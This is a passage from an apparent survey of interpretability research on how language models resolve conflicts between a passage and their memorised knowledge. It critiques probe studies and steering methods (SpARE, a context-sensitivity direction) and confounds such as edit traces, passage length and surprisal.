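All of these prompts contain a contradiction, so the probes might have learned something that applies only when the sources disagree. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided this by giving the model only one usable source at a time. They took Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could name an entity without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the entity, so the model had to complete the text from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in the passage for the model to copy.

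The AttriWiki dataset has 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. A linear probe on a weighted average of all layers reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token. (F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes.) Classifiers given only the prompt text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of the probe's performance but not most of it.

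Brink and colleagues then applied the AttriWiki probe to conflicting ParaRel prompts, which it had not seen in training. It scored 0.81 on Mistral, 0.77 on Llama and 0.79 on Qwen. Probes trained by the method of Tighidet and colleagues scored 0.75, 0.64 and 0.76. The AttriWiki probe therefore learned something other than the presence of a conflict, and what it learned carries over to conflicting prompts.

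The new probe has an advantage in this comparison because it reads the vector at the first token of the answer, when the model has already started to write Lyon or Paris. The older probes read the prompt, so they had to predict a choice that the new probe partly detects after it is made.

A probe trained on AttriWiki might also just learn whether the answer appears in the prompt. To check, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a small neural network's to 0.54, close to chance. So part of the signal seems to come from overlap with the prompt, though the linear probe uses more than that. When they gave the model a fact it had memorized together with an irrelevant passage, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

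On prompts where memory and the passage both supplied the answer, as with the Paris passage, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage. These attributions cannot be checked against the answers, because the model would give the same answer from either source.

### Steering the source with SpARE

A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the model would switch between answering from the context and answering from memory. They call their method SpARE.

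SpARE uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. For Llama 3 8B, the set has 131,072 features per layer, while the vector has 4,096 entries. Each feature is meant to stand for one thing, so that changing it has fewer side effects than changing the entries directly.

The method works as follows:

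1. Run the model on conflicting prompts and split them by whether it answers from context or memory.
2. Convert the hidden state at the last position into features, and calculate the mutual information between each feature and the source, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other.
3. Keep the features with the most mutual information. Those with a higher average in the context group become "context features", and the others "memory features".
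4. To steer a new prompt towards memory, reduce the context features and raise the memory features. Do the opposite to steer it towards the context.

The size of each change depends on the prompt. Suppose a context feature averages 3 when the model follows the passage. SpARE subtracts 3 if the feature's current value is 5, but only 1 if it is 1, because it never subtracts more than the current value. If a memory feature averages 4, SpARE adds 3 when the current value is 1 and nothing when it is 6. It then turns these changes back into a vector, multiplies the vector by a constant and adds the result to the hidden state. For Llama 3 8B, the constant is 2 and SpARE does this at layers 13 to 16.

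All the test prompts contained a conflict. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the intended source, without and with steering:

| Model and dataset | Towards memory | Towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Swap | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, NQ-Swap | 22.2 → 43.8 | 41.7 → 69.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQ-Swap | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Macnoise | 19.0 → 30.7 | 69.4 → 92.2 |
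| Llama 2 7B, Macnoise | 22.4 → 35.4 | 62.4 → 87.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Macnoise | 17.1 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 88.0 |

Steering towards the context works well. Steering towards memory roughly doubles the share of closed-book answers in most rows but leaves it below half. Putting worked examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt did almost as well for Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap, with 43.7% towards memory and 73.4% towards the context, but it requires changing the prompt.

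The features don't simply switch the model between the two sources. When Zhao and colleagues removed the features of the unwanted source without adding those of the other, the model never gave either the passage's answer or its own. Some of the features may be needed to produce any answer, or removing them may push the hidden state outside the range that later layers can handle. Adding features without removing any did worse than no steering.

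Even so, the results are good evidence that the model's answer depends on information related to the source. They aren't good evidence that it depends on information about conflict, because Zhao and colleagues chose the features by how well they predicted the source and used only prompts with a conflict. The difference between conflicting and agreeing passages therefore played no part in the selection.

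They then tested how steering affects the conflict probe. Steering conflicting prompts towards memory at layer 15 immediately made the probe worse at distinguishing them from agreeing prompts, and steering them towards the context made it better. But the Lyon passage was still in the prompt and the model's memory had not changed, so the conflict was the same as before. A probe that measured only conflict should have given the same score.

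General damage to the hidden state could explain a drop in performance, but it wouldn't easily explain a rise when the steering is reversed. It seems more likely that the conflict probe partly measures how strongly the model tends to answer from the passage. If so, the probe may miss conflicts more often when the model is about to answer from memory. An easy check would be to compare the probe's accuracy on unsteered conflicting prompts when the model answers Lyon with its accuracy when the model answers Paris. Zhao and colleagues don't report the two figures separately.

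### A direction that switches the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, isolated the choice between context and memory more directly. They used pairs of prompts with the same question and the same passage, such as one in which the capital of France is London. They told the model to ignore the context in one prompt and to rely only on the context in the other. Both prompts contain the same conflict, so its presence can't explain a difference between their activations.

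They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on this task, reaching 85 to 95% accuracy. They then used activation patching to find the layers that mattered. They ran one prompt, saved the outputs of some attention blocks at the last token, and inserted them while the model processed the other prompt. If the answer changed from London to Paris, those outputs carried information that the model used to choose between the two answers.

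In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that controls whether the answer comes from the passage or from memory. Setting the hidden state's value along this direction switches the source. They derived the direction from a model fine-tuned to follow explicit instructions about which source to use, but it also worked in versions without this fine-tuning, including base models, on prompts without such instructions. This suggests that the direction doesn't represent only the instruction.

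This is stronger evidence for a source signal than SpARE provides, because Minder and colleagues held the passage and question constant and changed only the source. A similar test for conflict would move the hidden state along the conflict probe's direction without changing its component along the source direction. It would have to measure a behaviour other than the choice of answer, such as whether the output mentions that the passage contradicts the model's memory.

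### How models combine the two sources

More recent work suggests that a model can hold both answers at once. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, tracks individual entities through the layers. An ordinary probe has fixed classes, so it can't detect an arbitrary name. The paper's probe marks the entity of interest with special tokens and uses a small trained addition to the model's weights to process them. One could then estimate how much information about Lyon and about Paris the hidden state contains at each layer.

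In the experiments, different sets of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) carried contextual and parametric knowledge. When the sources conflict, traces of both answers persist across layers. When they agree, information about the shared answer builds up, and the amount that builds up determines how much it influences the output. This resembles the example in which Lyon has a strength of 8 and Paris has a strength of 6. A conflict probe may therefore detect that a prompt has two weaker candidate answers instead of one strong one.

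There is some disagreement over whether attention heads divide neatly into memory heads and context heads. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that they don't, because the same head can carry both kinds of information at once. Describing longer answers may also require more than a single scale from memory to context, since one sentence can draw heavily on both. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) uses two dimensions to track how memory and context jointly shape each token in the explanations that models write alongside their answers.

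Some components affect the choice of source only slightly. In the follow-up study *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked at entropy neurons, which change how confident the model's output is but have little effect on the ranking of possible tokens. They replaced the activations of 12 such neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5 with their average values. This changed the source more often than doing the same to almost all of 100 random sets of neurons. But only 0.4% of the answers from memory switched to the context, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The effect was larger, at 2.5%, on answers that had matched neither source. So these neurons have a causal effect on the source, but they can't explain most of the model's choices.

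Interventions can also test whether timing matters, which the peaks of two probes can't settle. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) compares conflicts across modalities, with text as the baseline. It uses back-patching, which copies a representation from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. This lowered the share of answers from memory, which suggests that the context has less influence when its information becomes usable too late. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the share of answers matching neither source stayed near zero until the last layer, which suggests that the drop didn't come from the models giving unrelated answers. For Ministral, that share began to rise at around layer 30, but the share of answers from the context rose as well.

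## Edit traces, surprise and topic as rival explanations

The passages used to train a conflict probe usually differ in more than whether they agree with the model's memory. A program may have altered the Lyon passage but not the Paris one, Lyon is a less likely word than Paris after "The capital of France is", and the Lyon passage may be longer or come from a different author. If such a difference correlates with the conflict label throughout the training data, a probe can score 90% by detecting that difference instead of the conflict, and testing it on more data of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

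### Traces of the edit

The program behind NQ-Swap replaces the answer and leaves the other words alone. For example, it might change Paris to Lyon in the text "Paris is the capital of France. Millions of people visit the city to see the Louvre." The second sentence then no longer fits the first, and a probe could use the mismatch.

This kind of mismatch can also occur without a conflict with memory. For example, a passage about an obscure village might say, "Anna Kovacs became mayor in 2011. She also runs the bakery." If the program changes Anna Kovacs to David Osei, "She" clashes with the new name. The passage can't contradict the memory of a model that never learned who the mayor is, but a detector of such mismatches would still flag the passage.

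The grammar check by Longpre and colleagues gives a rough idea of how accurate a probe could be using only the crudest edit traces. A probe that detected only the passages their graders found ungrammatical would correctly flag 16% of the corpus substitutions and correctly pass 98% of the originals, an accuracy of 57%. That is far below 80 or 90%, but a probe could score higher by also detecting mismatches of meaning, such as the Louvre being in Lyon.

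### Length, style and topic

ConflictQA avoids leftover names because language models write both the passages that contradict memory and those that agree with it from scratch. But the two kinds differ in length and style. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) uses 1,244 passages of each kind to study how context changes a model's representation of truth. The contradicting passages average 82.4 words and the agreeing ones 50.8. The contradicting passages are also harder to read, with a Flesch reading ease score of 46.0 against 53.9.

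Adarsh and colleagues give only average lengths, so the overlap between the two groups is unknown. If the lengths in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 words, a rule that called every passage over 66 words a conflict would be right about 79% of the time, without any information about the question, the answer or the model's memory. A probe at the last position could do something similar if the activations there vary with prompt length.

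Topic can reveal the label when the two classes contain different questions. Most conflict datasets avoid this by using each question once in each class. Source probes lack this protection because the model's answer determines which class a prompt belongs to. Bae and colleagues, for example, used questions about capital cities and Olympic gold medallists. When the prompt contained a false statement about a capital, Llama 3 8B still answered from memory 96 to 99% of the time, depending on the statement's wording. For the Olympic questions, it followed the false statement 65 to 77% of the time and answered from memory in under 10% of cases. With equal numbers of capital and Olympic questions, a probe that only recognised the topic could correctly predict the source of about 95% of the answers that came from context or memory.

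### Surprisal

Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives a piece of text. If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" and Lyon a probability of 0.001, the surprisal is about 0.1 for Paris and 6.9 for Lyon. The model predicts the next token at every position, so its activations may well carry information about how badly a prediction failed. A conflict probe could then be detecting unlikely text rather than conflict.

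Tighidet and colleagues chose the least likely false objects to be sure that the model hadn't learned the false associations in training. Their prompts therefore include sentences such as "Harney County has its capital city in Taiwan" and "Craiova is located in the continent of India". Because every prompt has an unlikely object, a source probe can't use the mere presence of one to predict whether the model will answer from context or memory.

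A conflict probe trained on sentences like these, with true sentences as the agreeing class, would have a more serious problem. It could score very well by separating nonsense from sense, but then miss a realistic conflict, such as a report that puts a company's headquarters in the wrong city of the right country. Tighidet and colleagues had no agreeing sentences in their data, which they list as a limitation, so their results don't show how such a probe would perform.

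### Is surprisal a confound?

Whether surprise is a rival explanation depends on which probability is meant. The closed-book answer is more or less the one the model gives the highest probability when it sees only the question, so other answers have higher surprisal there. Lyon conflicts with the model's memory because the model gives it a lower probability than Paris. A probe that tracked this *closed-book surprisal* would therefore be tracking something very close to conflict itself, and it would be strange to count that against the probe.

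Conflict and surprisal don't match exactly, because conflict is a yes-or-no label and surprisal is a matter of degree. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.35 and the passage's answer 0.34, the passage conflicts with memory, but its answer is barely more surprising than the model's own. A probe that missed this case would arguably be working correctly, since the model gives the two answers almost the same probability.

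*In-passage surprisal*, or how unlikely the words are to the model given the passage so far, is a confound because it can change while the conflict stays the same. For example, a passage might say that parliament voted to move the capital from Paris to Lyon, describe how the ministries moved, and end with "The capital of France is now Lyon". Lyon is easy to predict by then, but the passage still contradicts what the model would answer without it. "The capital of France, famous for its penguin races, is Paris" contains very unlikely text but agrees with the model's memory of the capital. A probe that flags the second text but not the first is detecting unlikely wording rather than conflict.

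Most edited datasets raise both kinds of surprisal, because the swapped name is unlikely as an answer and unexpected in its sentence. To find out which one a probe uses, researchers need passages where only one is high.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

An easy check is to train a second classifier on the same labels using only the text of the prompt. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the activations contain information about the model's memory.

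*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how much difference this comparison can make. Its probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse, not whether a passage conflicts with the model's memory. But like most conflict probes, they read the last position of the prompt, and they have the same problem.

Kazei put 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B and trained a probe at each layer. The prompts were then scored with four classifiers that had no access to the activations:

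- a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the question, with more weight on the rarer ones (a method called TF-IDF)
- a logistic regression on simple features such as the question's length, its number of capitalised words and any year it mentions
- the same features plus the question's subject area
- all of the above plus the category of the question (well known, obscure, or about events after the model's training cutoff)

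The main measure is the best probe's accuracy minus the best accuracy among these classifiers. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives percentage points.

| What the probe predicts | Always guessing the more common class | Best classifier without activations | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
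| Correct answer, obscure questions | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Question is about events after the cutoff | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | +3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |

On questions from before the cutoff, simple features of the question account for 29 of the 32 points by which the probe beats guessing, so the probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents whether it can answer. On obscure questions, those features predict better than the probe does. The cutoff probe reaches 98.2%, but nearly every question about a later event names a year, so that label can also be predicted from the text.

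The probe's gain over the baseline would be slightly positive on average even without any real signal, because the probe's figure is the best of 29 layers and the baseline is the best of only four classifiers. Kazei also shuffled the labels to see what gains arise by chance, and concluded that gains of around one point aren't evidence of anything.

Comparison with text classifiers can also support a probe. On PopQA, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correctness probe beat the best text classifier by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. These results come from one study of small models, but the gain for Llama is too large to dismiss as noise.

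A word count would be too weak a baseline for conflict probes. In NQ-Swap the substitutes are answers to other questions, so a name like Taiwan can appear in both classes and reveals little on its own. The baseline would have to use the whole passage, as a small language model fine-tuned to spot edits would.

A strong text classifier also has a memory, which is a problem. If it has learned that Paris is the capital of France, it can flag the Lyon passage without access to the probed model's activations. One way to avoid this is to test on questions where the two models give different closed-book answers. The text classifier should then do badly, while a probe that depends on its own model's memory should still do well.

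### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task keeps the inputs and the probe but assigns random labels that are consistent across the training and test data. In a conflict dataset, one could toss a coin for each name and use the result to label every prompt whose passage supports that name. If Lyon gets a 1, every prompt whose passage supports Lyon counts as positive, including those in the test set. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising names.

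If a probe scored 90% on conflict and 85% on the random labels, much of the first result might come from memorised names. A score near 50% on the random labels would be evidence against that explanation, but not against an edit trace or surprisal, because labels assigned by coin toss are unrelated to both. A random-label control therefore tests the probe's capacity, and researchers need other controls to find out which property of the passages it uses.

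Labelling each prompt by a separate coin toss wouldn't work as a control, because no probe could predict the labels of new prompts. The score on held-out data would be close to 50% however much the probe had memorised.

### Changing the edit without changing the conflict

A more direct test of the edit trace is to make the same edit to facts the model doesn't know. Researchers could train a probe on well-known facts, then give it the original passage about the village mayor and a copy with the name swapped. The model has no clear answer of its own, so neither name should conflict with its memory more than the other. If the probe still scores the edited version higher, it is at least partly detecting the edit.

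This needs very little new data. A closed-book test would split the 4,746 NQ-Swap pairs that Laraspata and colleagues used by whether Llama 3 8B answers the question correctly without any context. A probe that responds to conflict should separate the pairs much better where the model answers correctly.

Facts that the model gets wrong allow a sharper test. In the earlier example of *The Cardinal*, the unedited passage names Otto Preminger, which conflicts with the model's answer from memory, Martin Ransohoff. Replacing Preminger with Ransohoff makes the passage agree with memory. A conflict probe should then score the original passage higher, while a detector of edits should score the edited passage higher.

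Researchers can also remove the trace by making the edit consistent. Macnoise does this, but only its conflicting passages are GPT output. A simple fix is to have the same model rewrite the agreeing passages at about the same length without changing the answer, which would also remove most of the difference in length and style.

The last control is to match passages on surprisal. Researchers can calculate the surprisal of each word in a passage from the model's own probabilities, then compare conflicting and agreeing passages with similar values at the answer, such as those between 3 and 4. They should match on in-passage surprisal, because matching on closed-book surprisal would leave mostly questions where the model hardly prefers its own answer, and so would remove much of the conflict along with the confound.

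These tests lead to different predictions depending on what the probe detects:

| Comparison | If it detects conflict | If it detects edits | If it detects in-passage surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and edited passage, fact unknown to the model | similar scores | edited passage higher | edited passage usually higher |
| Original and edited passage, edit inserts the model's own wrong answer | original higher | edited passage higher | could go either way |
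| Agreeing and conflicting passage, same model rewrote both | conflicting passage higher | similar scores | smaller difference |
| Agreeing and conflicting passage, same in-passage surprisal | conflicting passage higher | depends on the edit | similar scores |

### Controls in the conflict studies

Zhao and colleagues used three kinds of passage but trained a separate probe on each, so each probe could have relied on a different cue. A more informative test would train a probe on NQ-Swap and test it on Macnoise, which doesn't have the mismatched names.

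Tighidet and colleagues controlled for topic by testing their source probe on unseen groups of relations, and also ran the first-token control. They didn't compare the probe with a text-only classifier or vary how unlikely the false objects were.

Brink and colleagues compared their source probe with classifiers given only the prompt, and the classifiers did clearly worse. That comparison covers only the source of the answer, so conflict probes still need a similar comparison. Bae and colleagues used neither a text-only baseline nor a control task, but they tested their probe on a very different kind of conflict.

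### From questions to code

If a probe has learned to detect conflict in general, it should work on conflicts unlike those in its training data. Bae and colleagues trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested them on Python programming tasks. They used three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

In the question-answering data, a short statement contradicts the model's answer. The simplest version has the form "The capital of France is Lyon". Other versions present the claim as recent news, attribute it to an authority such as the country's president, or do both.

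For the programming tasks, Bae and colleagues had the model write a solution and noted which functions and operators it used. They then told the model that one of these had been removed from Python or replaced by a new function with a different name. If the model had used `sorted`, for example, they might tell it that `sorted` no longer works in the latest version. If it still used `sorted`, they counted it as relying on its memory.

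The probes were highly accurate within each kind of task. On the questions, accuracy rose through the layers to between 97.6% and 99.4% at the last layer. On the programming tasks, it reached 100% by layer 4 in the 3B model, layer 6 in the 1B model and layer 12 in the 8B model, counting layers from 0.

When they tested the question-answering probes on the programming tasks, accuracy was mostly near 50%, which is chance for this test set:

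| Model | Best layer on questions | Accuracy on code at that layer | Best accuracy on code at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | layer 15 (97.55%) | 51.53% | 60.82% (layer 3) |
| 3B | layer 27 (99.04%) | 46.78% | 60.15% (layer 2) |
| 8B | layer 31 (99.37%) | 50.00% | 80.65% (layer 20) |

In the 8B model, accuracy rises to 56.48% at layer 18, 63.07% at layer 19 and 80.65% at layer 20, then falls to 72.66% at layer 21 and back to 50.00% at layer 22. The paper's abstract reports the 80.65%, which is the best result from 76 layers across the three models. Someone who had only the questions would have had no reason to pick layer 20, and choosing the layer with the best accuracy on questions would have given exactly 50% on code.

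The results tables list the linear probe's 80.65% with a spread of only 0.04 points over five random seeds, but that spread probably belongs to the small non-linear network that Bae and colleagues also trained. The tables give both probes the same spread at every layer, and it is 0.00 wherever the network scored exactly 50.00%, even at layers where the linear probe did not. So it isn't clear how much the 80.65% would change with a different seed.

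The network's results don't point to a common location either. Its accuracy is highest at layer 9 in the 1B model (74.24%) and layer 26 in the 8B model (65.70%). At layer 20 of the 8B model, where the linear probe peaks, the network scores 50.04%.

In the 3B model, the linear probe's accuracy at layer 23 drops to 28.41%. On a balanced test set, this is as informative as 71.59%, but the probe tends to swap the two kinds of programming prompt. A general conflict signal shouldn't change sign between tasks, whereas a surface property easily could, for example if conflicting prompts scored higher on it than the others among the questions but lower among the programming tasks.

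The many accuracies of exactly 50.00% probably mean that the probe gave every programming prompt the same label. This can happen if moving from questions to code shifts all the probe's scores past the cut-off. Such a shift would leave AUROC unchanged, so the probes might still rank conflicting prompts above the others in some of these layers. Layer 20 might stand out only because the cut-off happened to suit its scores. Bae and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so their results could be compatible with either successful transfer or complete failure.

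Bae and colleagues draw two different conclusions from this experiment. In the section on probing, they write that a general concept of conflict "is not strongly linearly embedded" in these models, and that the models mostly rely on features of the particular domain. They add that a more general representation begins to appear as models get larger. In their final conclusions, they write that the general concept exists in a large enough model. The first conclusion fits the results better, since the second rests on four neighbouring layers of one model.

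Their steering results are also weak evidence for a general concept. Steering the 8B model on programming tasks with a probe trained on the questions changed the source of the answer in 12.6% of the cases where it could have changed. The rate was 2.8% for the 1B model and 2.9% for the 3B model. The abstract describes 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table lists it as the success rate itself.

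### What the labels in the code study record

Bae and colleagues describe their classes as answers from memory and answers from context, which would make theirs a source probe. Their appendix suggests otherwise, because it lists the data as "conflict" and "true" statements: 871 and 237 about capitals, 1,398 and 871 about the Olympics, and 234 of each for code.

The accuracy figures fit those counts. Together, the two question sets contain 2,269 conflict statements and 1,108 true ones, so always guessing "conflict" would be right 67% of the time. At layer 0, where a probe has little information to use, accuracy on the questions is 66 to 67% for all three models. If the labels recorded the source of the answer, the balance would differ between models, because the 1B model followed every false statement about the Olympics while the 8B model often didn't. The code labels would also be uneven,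 since all three models wrote most of their code from memory, but they are split evenly.

The probe was therefore most likely trained to distinguish prompts with a conflicting statement from prompts without one, contrary to the paper's description. A statement can also be true without agreeing with the model's memory. A 1B model has presumably memorized few Olympic winners, so some of the true statements probably contradict its closed-book answers.

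Other details of the data may also reveal the label. To measure how often the models follow false statements, Bae and colleagues paired 30 questions with 29 wrong answers each. This makes 870 pairs, almost exactly the number of conflict statements about capitals. If these are the same statements, the conflict class covers only 30 countries, while the 237 true statements presumably cover most of the world. A probe could then become much more accurate by learning which 30 countries are in the conflict class.

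The code data look even easier to classify. Every conflict template contains the words "has been deprecated", and the paper gives no template for a true statement about code. If the "true" prompts are just the programming tasks with nothing added, searching for the word "deprecated" would separate the classes perfectly. That would also explain why the probes reach 100% so early. A text-only baseline would have tested this in a few minutes.

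This changes what the 80.65% might mean. The layer-20 probe learned a signal from false claims about capitals and medals that also identifies prompts in which a familiar function no longer works. The signal could be conflict with memory, but surprisal is a serious alternative because both kinds of prompt also contain an unexpected claim.

### From edited facts to retrieved documents

The probe from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, trained on MQuAKE's edited facts, transferred much better. Its input is one statement at a time, without a question.

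The paper tests the probe on three benchmarks for answering questions from retrieved text. ConFiQA has passages with one or more false facts, the version of SQuAD used here also has conflicts over single facts, and FaithEval has conflicts that arise from a chain of reasoning. Accuracy was as follows:

| Model | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
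| Qwen2.5 | 96.5% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98.4% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 82.6% |

The probe loses 10 to 17 points on the new benchmarks but stays far above chance, whereas the results on code were near 50%. This is weaker evidence for a general conflict signal than it seems, because the training and test data are much more alike here. All the datasets consist of short factual statements in ordinary English, with conflicts that researchers inserted.

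Suppose a probe learns only to detect when an object doesn't fit its subject, as in "The Louvre is in Lyon". It does well on MQuAKE because the edit has replaced the object, and on ConFiQA because a false fact also joins a subject to the wrong object. Transfer from MQuAKE to ConFiQA therefore rules out cues that occur only in the training data, such as MQuAKE's wording, but not cues that both datasets share.

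Probing single statements removes some possible edit traces, because there is no surrounding text for the new name to clash with. With FaithEval, the probe is also less likely to be simply detecting swapped names, because the conflicts come from reasoning. Surprisal remains a problem in every case, because a statement that contradicts well-known facts is nearly always unlikely. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* doesn't include a text-only classifier in its evaluation of the probe, which would be particularly useful for statements this short.

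The results also don't show that the signal is linear. The probe is a three-layer neural network trained on 1,000 examples. The paper's evidence for linear separability is a t-SNE plot, which reduces the hidden states to two dimensions. Two groups that look separate in such a plot may not be linearly separable in the original space, because t-SNE distorts distances. A logistic regression on the same hidden states would have tested linear separability directly.

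What the probe detects may not matter much for the retrieval system. On FaithEval with Llama 3.1, answers scored an F1 of 74.4 with the probe, 61.7 without it and 60.3 with a random probe. Marking unlikely statements could help a model attend to a document even if those statements don't conflict with its memory. The distinction matters when someone uses the probe's score as evidence of what the model has in memory.

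### Is there one conflict direction?

So far no study has shown a single linear direction that detects context-memory conflict across different tasks and kinds of passage. The code experiment found a possible direction in a few layers of one model, but its labels are doubtful. The MQuAKE probe works on several datasets, but it isn't linear and all the conflicts in those datasets are artificial.

Kazei's results suggest that training a probe on each dataset and measuring the angles between the probes' weight vectors could be a misleading way to look for a common direction. Three methods for finding a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B produced vectors 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing the hidden state along any of them made most wrong answers begin like a refusal. Conflict probes could likewise have quite different weights and still respond to the same property, especially since each probe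 also adapts to the quirks of its own dataset.

Three models from one family are also too few to show that larger models develop a more general representation. In Kazei's tests of correctness probes, model family mattered more than size. On PopQA, the gain over the text baseline was about 1.4 points higher for Qwen3-4B than for Qwen3-1.7B, but about 19 points higher for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-4B, even though the Llama model is smaller. The Llama probe also kept 81% of its advantage over guessing on other datasets, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost all of theirs. If conflict probes behave similarly, the peak in Llama 3 8B might not appear in another 8B model.

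A convincing test would use unedited documents. Facts that changed after a model's training, such as who holds an office or which functions a software library contains, produce real conflicts between the model's memory and ordinary, well-written text. For the agreeing class, researchers could use documents of the same type and date about facts that haven't changed. If a linear probe trained on edited passages still scored the conflicting documents higher, as measured by AUROC, traces of editing couldn't explain the result. Matching the documents on in-passage surprisal would then address surprise, the other main alternative explanation.

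## When truth labels and conflict labels coincide

A truth probe is a linear probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. Anyone who wants to train one on passages will find ready-made data in the conflict studies, which pair ordinary Wikipedia text with versions that give a false answer. But a probe could score 95% on such data without detecting truth at all. The argument for this has four steps:

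1. Researchers often build conflict datasets only from questions that the model answers correctly from memory.
2. On those questions, a passage is false exactly when it conflicts with memory.
3. A probe trained on "true" and "false" therefore gets the same labels as a probe trained on "agrees with memory" and "conflicts with memory".
4. High accuracy on held-out data of the same kind can't show which of the two the probe has learned.

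Suppose a question has only one correct answer, T, the model's closed-book answer is M, and the passage's answer is P. The passage is false if P differs from T, and it conflicts with memory if P differs from M. When M and T are the same, the passage is therefore false exactly when it conflicts with memory. This may not hold if a question has several correct answers. For example, if the question asks for an official language of Switzerland, the model says German from memory and the passage says French, the passage gives a different answer but is still true.

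The third step holds because training on the same activations and labels gives the same probe. When two labels agree on every training example, they are *aliased*, and we can't tell from the data which one the probe has learned.

The fourth step holds because the test questions went through the same filter as the training questions. Adding more questions from the same source, or a second dataset with the same filter, doesn't help distinguish a truth detector from a conflict detector. A few test prompts where the two labels disagree don't help much either. If the labels disagree on 2% of the prompts, a perfect conflict detector still scores 98% as a truth detector, and the conflict probes covered so far have error rates far above 2% for other reasons.

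### Do researchers keep only correct memories?

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied whether five recent models alert the user when a document contradicts the models' memory. From 142 suitable multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics, they kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. All the conflicting documents support a wrong option, so the labels "false" and "conflicts with memory" apply to the same documents.

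In NQ-Swap, the two labels coincide for a different reason. The agreeing passage is always the original Wikipedia text, which supports the reference answer. Requiring that passage to match the model's closed-book answer therefore leaves only the questions where the model gives the reference answer from memory. Zhao and colleagues define their two groups of prompts this way. In their steering paper, though, the only questions for which they report requiring correct closed-book answers are a separate set of 128 per dataset and model, which supplied the worked examples in the prompts.

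Laraspata and colleagues don't describe a closed-book test, so their "conflict" and "non-conflict" labels are in effect truth labels. The data probably include many questions that the model gets wrong from memory. Those questions could separate truth from conflict, but nobody can identify them without the model's closed-book answers.

ConflictQA is a clear exception, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that the model answered wrongly and contradicted those answers with true passages. Llama 2 7B answered about 3,440 PopQA questions correctly, and 8,027 questions remained after filtering. Even if every correctly answered question survived the filters, the model got at least 57% of the remaining questions wrong. Most of the passages in this set that conflict with the model's memory are therefore true, and most of those that agree with it are false.

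Some researchers study only conflicts in which the model's memory is wrong. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) removed every question that the model answered correctly closed-book. For the remaining questions, they showed it the unedited document. They also removed answers that don't contradict the document, which handles questions with several correct answers. Every conflicting passage in their data is true. Under the annotation guide in *ParamMute* (2025), an example is likewise a conflict when the model's answer disagrees with both the reference answer and the passage, so the model's memory is wrong in those conflicts too.

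Kortukov and colleagues write that earlier work studied only documents that contradict correct memories, and they illustrate this with the Paris and Néma example from ConflictQA. That claim is too strong, because the same dataset contains a counterexample, Otto Preminger and *The Cardinal*. The first step of the argument therefore holds for some datasets, and researchers have to check it for each one. Keeping only correct memories can also remove a lot of data. On Natural Questions, researchers would have to discard the 54% of questions that met Kortukov and colleagues' criteria for a wrong memory in Llama 2 7B.

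### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly from memory, and each question comes with one true and one false passage. A perfect conflict detector flags every passage that contradicts the model's closed-book answer. Someone then uses this detector as a truth detector, treating every flagged passage as false.

On the 800 questions, the detector labels all 1,600 passages correctly. On the other 200, the true passage always conflicts with the model's memory, so the detector always wrongly labels it false. If a false passage about *The Cardinal* repeats the model's wrong answer, Ransohoff, it agrees with memory and the detector wrongly labels it true. If the false passage names someone else, the detector correctly labels it false.

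| False passages for the other 200 questions | Memory right (800 questions) | Memory wrong (200 questions) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
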